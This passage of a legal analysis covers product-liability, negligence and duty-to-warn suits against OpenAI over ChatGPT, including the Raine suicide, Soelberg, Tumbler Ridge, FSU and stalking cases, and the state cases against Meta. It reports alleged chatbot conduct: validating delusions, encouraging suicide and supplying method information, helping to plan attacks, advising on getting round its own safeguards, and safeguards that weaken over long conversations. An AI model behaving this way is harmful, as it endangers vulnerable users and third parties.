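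Much of their case rests on OpenAI's written rules for its models. Guidelines from 2022 listed self-harm among the subjects on which ChatGPT should refuse requests. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, in which it told the model to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take "extra care" with the subject.

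The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A boy saying that life feels meaningless is doing none of these, so the Raines' lawyers overstate the rule when they call it a ban on any discussion of suicide. The 2025 rules also prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the transcripts are accurate, GPT-4o broke that rule many times.

In the Tesla case, Judge Bloom could compare McGee's car with the design Tesla intended. A language model's behaviour, however, comes from training and can depart from the developer's written rules. Such a fault fits the definition of a design defect because it is present in every copy of the model. The Raines' lawyers say that ChatGPT worked exactly as designed, but for strict liability they may not need to show that OpenAI wanted these replies. OpenAI's intentions matter more to the negligence claims.

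National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody can trace a particular reply to a line of code, so it may be hard to say which alternative design would have prevented it. This is a problem for the claim about agreeable replies, because retraining a model to be less agreeable may also change its other behaviour. It matters much less for a separate program that monitors and stops conversations.

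Edelson PC says that OpenAI already had such tools. According to the firm, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. Discovery would have to establish when the software produced those scores. If it did so while Adam was writing, OpenAI had warnings and ignored them, but if the lawyers ran the messages through it after his death, the scores show only what OpenAI could have detected. The software gave the last photograph he sent a 0% risk score, although ChatGPT had months of context by then, so a safeguard that judged messages one at a time would have missed the danger.

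The allegation that OpenAI shortened its testing concerns the company's conduct rather than its product. It therefore matters directly to a negligence claim, while strict liability depends on whether GPT-4o was defective, however long OpenAI tested it. According to the Raines' lawyers, Altman moved the launch to May 13, 2024, to get ahead of a Google event the next day, and overruled staff who wanted more time. The lawyers also cite test results that OpenAI published with its next major model, GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts but 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

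A 26.5% failure rate in a test depends on how the testers chose the conversations, so it does not mean that a quarter of real conversations went wrong. It does suggest that longer tests could have found the weakness. GPT-4o had been on the market for 11 months when Adam died, so OpenAI can argue that a rushed week in 2024 is too remote from his death. The Raines can answer that OpenAI had those months to find and fix the problem.

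### Two tests for one defect

The Raines rely on the consumer-expectation test to argue that ChatGPT should have ended the dangerous conversations, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Most parents would probably not expect a homework helper to keep discussing suicide methods with a teenager who had described his own attempts.

OpenAI could object that jurors should not use this test. In 1994 the California Supreme Court limited it to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience, and sent more technical questions to the risk-utility test. How a model should behave after thousands of messages sounds like a technical question, so the Raines will want the judge to ask instead whether it should help a child plan his death, which does not sound technical.

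California's risk-utility test favors plaintiffs more than the general version does. Since a 1978 decision, a plaintiff has had to show only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, given the severity and likelihood of the danger and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. If nobody can explain why GPT-4o wrote what it wrote, that uncertainty may hurt OpenAI more than the Raines.

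The result depends heavily on which alternative the jurors have in mind. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rule that ended all these conversations would cut off some people who had nobody else to talk to, and OpenAI could call clinicians to testify to that. The Raines also have support from clinicians, a group of whom urged in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

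The Raines would have a better chance if they proposed a narrower design than a return to the 2022 rule as they describe it. ChatGPT could withhold information about suicide methods from everyone. When a user reports repeated suicide attempts, it could also stop ordinary conversation and direct him to human help. These changes would affect other users little, and they target the conduct the Raines consider worst.

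### Why suicide is hard to attribute

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

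By Edelson PC's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. It made about one referral for every 13 mentions. Neither the mention count nor the referral count is very informative, because a sentence recommending a suicide hotline is also a mention of suicide, and a referral does little good if the rest of the reply helps with a suicide plan.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions, such as when the defendant had caused a mental illness that left the person unable to control the impulse. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to professionals. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's developer should not have a greater duty than a pastor.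 The Raines can reply that Nally was about failing to prevent a suicide, while they allege that ChatGPT encouraged one and supplied information for it.

In a September 2025 interview, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week talk about suicide with ChatGPT and then kill themselves. He got that figure by assuming that a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week had used ChatGPT. The Raines' lawyers treat the estimate as an admission, but many users of such a common product will die by suicide whatever it does. Heavy use before a death is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it, unless the conversations themselves show an influence.

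California jurors decide whether a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, and a victim's existing vulnerability does not excuse the defendant. Still, the plaintiffs must persuade jurors that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently. The transcripts are unusually full evidence of his state of mind, but the two sides will interpret them differently.

Other plaintiffs avoid this difficulty but face others. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide, had no history of mental health problems, and that police found no family or emotional cause. That removes the most obvious rival explanation, but his father describes only "a few conversations" over three months, whereas Adam used ChatGPT for several hours a day. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks had no earlier mental illness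 either. He survived what he describes as a delusional crisis, so he can testify about what he believed and why, and OpenAI's lawyers can question him in front of a jury.

### OpenAI's other defences

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, as National Law Review notes. If Schulman agrees that it is a service, the strict liability claims could fail before the court applies the design tests. Chambers describes a trend towards asking whether a feature resembles something product law already covers, such as a warning or a safeguard. That approach would help the Raines. If they lost on this point, they would still have their negligence claims.

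According to press reports, OpenAI's answer also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms of use required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the chatbot for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to work. California law gives the Raines some support, because misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will confide in a chatbot that encourages it. Minors can also usually cancel contracts, and manufacturers cannot use contract terms to escape strict liability for injuring consumers. A jury could still assign part of the fault to Adam and reduce the damages, as the Tesla jury did with McGee.

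OpenAI could also raise the First Amendment defence that Character Technologies relied on. A 2014 Minnesota Supreme Court decision suggests how a judge might apply it in a suicide case. The defendant had gone online to persuade strangers to kill themselves. The court held that the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide violated free speech, but it upheld the ban on assisting suicide, even when the assistance consisted of words. On that approach, the Raines would have a stronger claim based on the information ChatGPT gave Adam about methods than on its sympathetic remarks about his wish to die.

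OpenAI also reportedly raised Section 230 as a defense. The Raines would answer that they are suing over ChatGPT's design rather than published content, an argument that has worked against some social media companies. OpenAI would also have to show that someone else provided ChatGPT's replies, and under the statute anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider.

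Section 230 might protect a chatbot that reproduces a web page word for word, on the argument that the chatbot only draws on other people's writing. But nobody else wrote the replies Adam received, so the Raines have no other author to sue. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not protect text composed by AI, though his remark has no legal force. The Section 230 defence is also hard to combine with the First Amendment one, because OpenAI would have to call the replies somebody else's information under the first and its own expression under the second, unless it relied there only on its users' right to receive them.

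### Medical advice

Plaintiffs have begun to apply the same theories to physical illness. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce her anti-seizure medicine, and that she died as a result. They accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a plaintiff who says that bad advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries.

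Causation should be easier to prove here, because doctors can testify about what happens when an epileptic patient stops taking a drug, and nobody has to work out why someone wanted to die. The alternative design is harder to specify. A chatbot that refused all medical questions would be safer for these two people but useless to many others, so the plaintiffs would do better to propose a narrower limit, perhaps on advice about changing prescriptions.

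### The case OpenAI won

In May 2025, in a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters, a Georgia judge decided whether OpenAI had been careful enough. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon worked out that this was untrue and never published it. Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment.

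Cason held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the chatbot had responded that it could not open the link he gave it. On negligence, she found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, while OpenAI had shown that it worked to reduce false statements and told users about them. She declined to treat releasing a model known to make mistakes as negligence in itself, because that would impose liability without fault. Walters also conceded that he had lost nothing.

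The visible warnings and documented effort to reduce errors that helped OpenAI in Walters may not protect a developer in a case like Raine. Walters had to prove fault, whereas a strict liability claim does not require it. The Raines can also point to specific measures OpenAI could have taken, including some it had taken before. And a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not warn parents that its safeguards may weaken during a long conversation, which OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post on the day the Raines sued.

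### What OpenAI has changed

In the same post, OpenAI listed safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Within weeks it introduced parental controls, and in October 2025 it set up an advisory council on well-being. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to give likely minors a more restricted version, and in February it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* that it had kept training ChatGPT, with clinicians' help, to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

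Edelson PC dismissed the early measures as cosmetic. Parents had to find the controls and switch them on, a *Washington Post* reporter got round them in minutes, and none of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention. The firm also said the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide. OpenAI had described a system that would notify parents if it detected acute distress, so the dispute is partly about how well that system worked. The later changes may help the plaintiffs. California bars using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court has allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases, where they can show that a safer design was feasible.

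The lawsuits deserve some credit for these changes, probably most of all for how quickly the parental controls arrived. But they cannot have started the work, because OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update four months before the Raines sued, and the blog post it published on the day of the lawsuit described problems it must already have known about. OpenAI also faced other pressure at almost the same time, including a federal inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and a California statute in October. It attributed GPT-4o's removal to low use.

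OpenAI could also loosen its restrictions on ChatGPT without anyone's permission, because no court had ordered them. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman announced that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and would now relax the restrictions in most cases.

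## Harm to people who never used the chatbot: murder, shooting and stalking claims

Most of the ChatGPT suits described so far concern harm to the user. In others, a user killed, shot or threatened someone else, and the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who may never have opened an account.

The ordinary rule works against victims who never used the chatbot, because it does not require anyone to control another adult's behaviour or warn the people he might hurt. A customer who overhears a murder plot in a bar and tells no one is not liable to the victim's family. Judges make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim, such as a prison's relationship with its inmates. Someone who helped to create the danger cannot rely on the rule.

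### What Tarasoff requires of therapists

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, whom he did not name. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

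In Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), the California Supreme Court let Tarasoff's parents sue. It held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the facts, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The campus police also knew about the threat, but the court held that they owed Tarasoff no such duty because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, the patient.

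California has since narrowed the duty. In 1980 its Supreme Court rejected a claim against a county that had released a violent teenager, knowing he had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood. He killed a boy within a day. The court held that the county did not have to warn local parents or the police, because the teenager had not threatened anyone identifiable. In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police is not liable.

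### Whether OpenAI resembles a therapist

Mark Stacey's wife died in February 2026 when a ChatGPT user attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In an October filing he argued that OpenAI had a duty like the one in Tarasoff because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

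A chatbot company's lack of a therapist's licence is a weaker defence than it may seem. Licensing matters under the 1985 statute, but that statute protects therapists from lawsuits, so a company it doesn't cover doesn't get that protection. The 1976 decision rested on the general principle that special relationships can create a duty to protect. In 2018 the same court applied that principle to universities, holding that they must protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom.

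OpenAI's better argument is that its relationship with users differs from a therapist's with a patient. A therapist takes on a particular patient, assesses him and has some control over his treatment. OpenAI opens accounts for almost anyone, and many people use them for homework or recipes. If the duty covered only users who treat ChatGPT as a therapist, OpenAI would have to read conversations to identify those users.

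It is also unclear when a chatbot company knows about a threat. A therapist hears the threat in person, while ChatGPT can answer a threatening message without any employee seeing it. Courts generally treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, but they have not settled whether a message that only software has processed counts. Reviewing chat logs is also not an established profession, so juries have no professional standards for judging what a reviewer should have noticed.

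The 1980 decision makes it harder for plaintiffs to sue when the attacker never named a target. They can answer that the court was partly protecting public officials' freedom to decide whom to release, and that this reason doesn't apply to OpenAI.

If ChatGPT encouraged the violence, its role differs from a therapist's in a way that helps the plaintiffs. Poddar's psychologist had tried to stop him, whereas a company whose product urged a user on would have helped to create the danger, so the plaintiffs would not need a special relationship. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him killed another driver by forcing him off the road. The court held that the station owed the driver a duty and that the First Amendment did not excuse it. Later California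 courts have read the decision narrowly, and one refused to apply it to Ozzy Osbourne's "Suicide Solution" because the song did not urge listeners to act. A chatbot's replies to one person could be closer to the radio contest than a song is, depending on their content.

### The Soelberg murder-suicide

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT had told him that he was not crazy, that somebody had put computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

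First County Bank, the executor of Adams' estate, sued in state court in San Francisco, and its case later joined the coordinated proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in the same city on December 29, 2025, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. Only the bank's suit is on behalf of someone who never used ChatGPT. Soelberg was a user, and his estate says, much as the Raines do, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate people.

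Adams' estate may not need Tarasoff, because California has let bystanders sue the makers of defective products since 1969. It will have more trouble proving causation. A crime by someone else can break the chain of causation between a defect and an injury unless the crime was foreseeable. Adams' son, Soelberg, had gone through a divorce and struggled with alcohol, so OpenAI can point to other explanations for his state of mind. But violence against Adams was easier to foresee if ChatGPT had agreed with Soelberg that she was trying to kill him.

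On April 13, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal judge defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. His five-page ruling did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or whether ChatGPT was defective. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* accurately reports that the ruling allows the claims to proceed, but readers could mistake this for a finding that the claims are legally sound.

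Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve it. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as writing that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams' death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. Two courts may therefore interpret the same conversations differently. Jurors could find, for instance, that ChatGPT made Soelberg fear his mother but did not cause him to kill himself.

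A newer suit makes similar claims about a North Carolina woman. It alleges that ChatGPT fed her delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A survivor filed her own federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

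In September, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The argument about knowledge could mean that no employee read the gunman's messages, or that even a careful reader would not have recognised a plan in them. The second would be a much better defence, because if the messages did reveal a plan, the plaintiffs could say that OpenAI should have built a system to notice it.

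Florida is a difficult place to argue for a duty to warn. In 1991 one of its appeals courts refused to adopt Tarasoff even for psychiatrists, partly because violence is hard to predict. OpenAI can also cite a 2002 federal appeals decision about a school shooting in Kentucky. Victims' parents had sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the 14-year-old gunman had used. The court, applying Kentucky law, held that the companies owed the victims no duty because they could not have foreseen the shooting. But unlike a film studio, which learns nothing about individual viewers, OpenAI receives every message a user sends.

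The plaintiffs have a better precedent in Judge Conway's Character.AI ruling, which found that releasing a chatbot app could create a foreseeable risk and therefore a duty. But another federal judge in Florida doesn't have to follow that ruling, and it concerned a danger to a user rather than to someone else. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, lists the duty to identify users with bad motives among the core unresolved issues in the Florida cases. He also leaves open whether the state will turn out to be a leader or an outlier.

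### The stalking case

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously in San Francisco over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. She says the chatbot fed his delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. She says it also wrote false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Police had arrested him in January, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. According to the woman, he then got out of a mental health facility because of a procedural failure by the state.

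Her allegations come closer to Tarasoff than those in the Soelberg or Florida State cases. She says that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day, she says, a member of the safety team reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and restored it after deciding the suspension was a mistake. If this is true, someone at OpenAI had access to threats against identifiable people months before the lawsuit. The reviewer may have been checking only for weapons, though, without considering whether the man was a stalker.

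OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on April 8 and suspended the account that day. That is hard to reconcile with the woman's claim that she had already sent the company a notice of abuse.

On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he also gave OpenAI four days to hand the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers. This was a binding safety duty, but it protected only one person for about three weeks and required little of OpenAI because the account was already suspended. Because the order was temporary, Kahn did not have to decide whether OpenAI should have acted in August.

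### Tumbler Ridge

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases say OpenAI's staff recognised the danger and wanted to call the police. According to a complaint quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's automated systems flagged 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. Van Rootselaar opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the attack. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself.

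By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the attack, including suits by the local school district and the government of British Columbia. The plaintiffs say investigators at OpenAI judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Some accuse Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him of overruling the investigators to protect the company's image. They make that accusation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations affected the decision.

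The dispute about Lehane bears more on punitive damages than on whether OpenAI had a duty. In Tarasoff, too, a superior stopped further action, and the court did not ask whether he had a bad motive. The plaintiffs' more important allegation is that trained staff had concluded that Van Rootselaar was dangerous. OpenAI can answer that it did act by closing her account. The closure kept her from using ChatGPT for a while, but it protected nobody else once she opened a second account.

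The plaintiffs would still have to show that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. In Tarasoff, the campus police had a chance to stop Poddar but let him go. In a motion arguing that the cases belong in Canada, OpenAI said that the case involves British Columbia's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The list also suggests whom OpenAI might blame at a trial.

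The choice of country could decide which law applies, and a court applying British Columbia's law would not be bound by Tarasoff. The families reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules some of the families could recover little more than funeral costs.

On November 18 OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument addresses the claim that ChatGPT encouraged or assisted Van Rootselaar, but it does little to answer the claim that employees should have called the police, because that claim concerns the company's silence rather than anything ChatGPT wrote.

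Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has so far ruled on the narrower matter of whether to release the chat logs. On December 3 she refused to keep them secret and ordered their release on December 8, with limited redactions such as advice on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

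The magazine *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and told her how to get round its safeguards. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger, and rely less on the comparison with a therapist.

### Monitoring, privacy and the decision to call the police

OpenAI would have had a stronger defense on the duty to warn if it had no automated flags or investigators looking at Van Rootselaar's messages, because nobody could have accused it of ignoring its own staff. A duty that depends on actual knowledge therefore gives companies a reason to monitor less. Courts could remove that incentive by asking what a company should have known, as Tarasoff does for therapists, but then a company would have to search everyone's conversations to protect itself. OpenAI also could not simply stop monitoring, because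 the families in the coordinated cases are suing it for failing to act on signs of suicide.

Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. Human reviewers then recognise 80 of the 90 attackers and clear 99% of the wrongly flagged users. The police receive 180 names, 100 of which belong to innocent people. If the company skipped the review and reported everyone flagged, it would report ten more attackers, but fewer than one in 100 of the people it reported would be planning an attack.

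The ten attackers whom reviewers wrongly clear are the company's greatest legal risk, because its employees have read their messages. The ten whom the software never flagged may be just as dangerous, but it would be much harder for a plaintiff to show that the company knew about them. Reporting more people reduces the first risk, but police may then visit innocent users over a short story or an angry remark. Some people may also stop confiding violent thoughts that a good answer could have defused. A dissenting judge in Tarasoff similarly warned that less confidentiality for patients would mean less treatment and more violence.

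OpenAI has set its own threshold for reporting users to the police. In a blog post on the day the Raines sued in August 2025, it said it might refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. After the first Tumbler Ridge suits in April 2026, it stated more firmly that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In May it introduced a voluntary system for self-harm, described by Rinkerman, in which an adult can name a trusted person for OpenAI to contact. Consent solves much of the privacy problem in self-harm cases, but people planning a murder are unlikely to opt in to a similar system.

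OpenAI's threshold is stricter than the therapist's because it requires an imminent threat, while Tarasoff requires a serious danger. Poddar attacked about two months after telling his psychologist what he intended. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after OpenAI closed her account in June 2025, so the threat may well have been credible then without being imminent. OpenAI says it concluded at the time that the account did not meet its threshold. Sam Altman has since apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

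A company's policy does not determine what the law requires, although jurors may consider it when deciding whether the company was careful. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects that AI companies are regulating themselves and says they should have to report violent threats. Congress already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but does not require them to search for it. A similar rule for violent threats would limit the intrusion on privacy, but it would also give companies a reason not to look for them.

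## State attorneys general against OpenAI, and the Meta cases they resemble

Every state has a deceptive-practices law, which bars misleading or unfair business conduct. The attorney general can usually enforce it without proving that any particular consumer was injured, whereas a family that sues over a death has to show that the chatbot contributed to it. Nine states have sued OpenAI, mainly under these laws. Their complaints resemble earlier ones against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Meta cases have already led to verdicts and a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion.

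### The Los Angeles verdict

Private plaintiffs as well as states have sued social media companies. A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or K.G.M., brought the first private suit over addiction to reach a jury. She had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since childhood and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. Her case was a bellwether trial in a coordinated proceeding before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles, similar to the ChatGPT proceeding in San Francisco.

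Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products under strict liability law, so Kaley relied on negligence. The jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in the "design or operation" of its platform and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, Legal Reader reported. They also had to decide whether the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. On March 25, 2026, they answered yes to every question by ten votes to two, according to Good Morning America. A California civil verdict requires nine of twelve jurors.

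The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta 70% responsible and Google's YouTube 30%. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta's total came to $4.2 million.

On June 9 Kuhl refused to order a new trial or overturn the verdict. She held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment bars claims about addictive design features, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported. A published opinion on that appeal would also bind Judge Schulman in the ChatGPT cases, unless another California appeals court disagreed.

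The verdict helps the ChatGPT plaintiffs in one respect, because Kaley won on negligence without a strict liability claim. But her lawyers could challenge how the platforms delivered videos without challenging the videos themselves, which other people had made. In most of the ChatGPT cases, the alleged harm came from the replies, so design and content are harder to separate. OpenAI also has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because ChatGPT generated those replies.

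### New Mexico's two awards

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. The state had sued the company, accusing it of misleading consumers, knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

New Mexico's $375 million penalty was almost 90 times what Meta owed in Los Angeles because a state collects a penalty for each violation of consumer law, while a private plaintiff recovers for her own injury. New Mexico's statute allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations.

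In August 2026 a New Mexico court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce the harm to young people. The two awards total $942 million, which Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) credits to the consumer-protection "playbook" now used against OpenAI.

### What Meta agreed to change

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland on August 18. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Florida and New Mexico did not join, and Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The federal judge questioned the lawyers about the terms and approved the deal for 29 states the same day, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly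 OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported.

The agreement runs for ten years. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes its main design changes, as does a clause-by-clause criticism by the digital-rights group EFF (2026).

| Feature | Rule for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined, not counting videos of 22 minutes or more |
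| Night use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days |
| Pauses | Interruptions after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day |
| Likes | Counts hidden by default |
| Filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Feed | An option to see only posts from friends and followed accounts, in order of time |
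| Reports of harmful content | A response to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours |

Only a parent can lift the limits on daily and night use, and only after the teenager links their account to the parent's. The parent then receives a lot of information, including the names of everyone who messages the teenager. EFF objects that this is a bad trade-off for a teenager whose home is not safe. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, says she thinks the settlement relies on parents to police a design that Meta should have made safe. The settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, for instance.

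These protections depend on knowing who is under 18. Within a year, Meta must apply an age check to every user in the settling states. If it uses a commercial method, that method may misclassify as adults no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Misclassified teenagers could escape the limits without trying to cheat. Meta's own methods may be less accurate at first. The settlement sets no maximum for adults mistaken for minors, but they can appeal.

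An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will jointly choose the auditor, who will have access to raw data, internal documents and staff. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to trust the attorneys general to notice whether the changes work. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted Meta to be required to achieve measured reductions in harm, which is harder than installing a feature.

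### What depends on Meta's rivals

About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. Meta will owe the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap are subject to equivalent obligations and comparable payments. The daily limit would then drop to one hour, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

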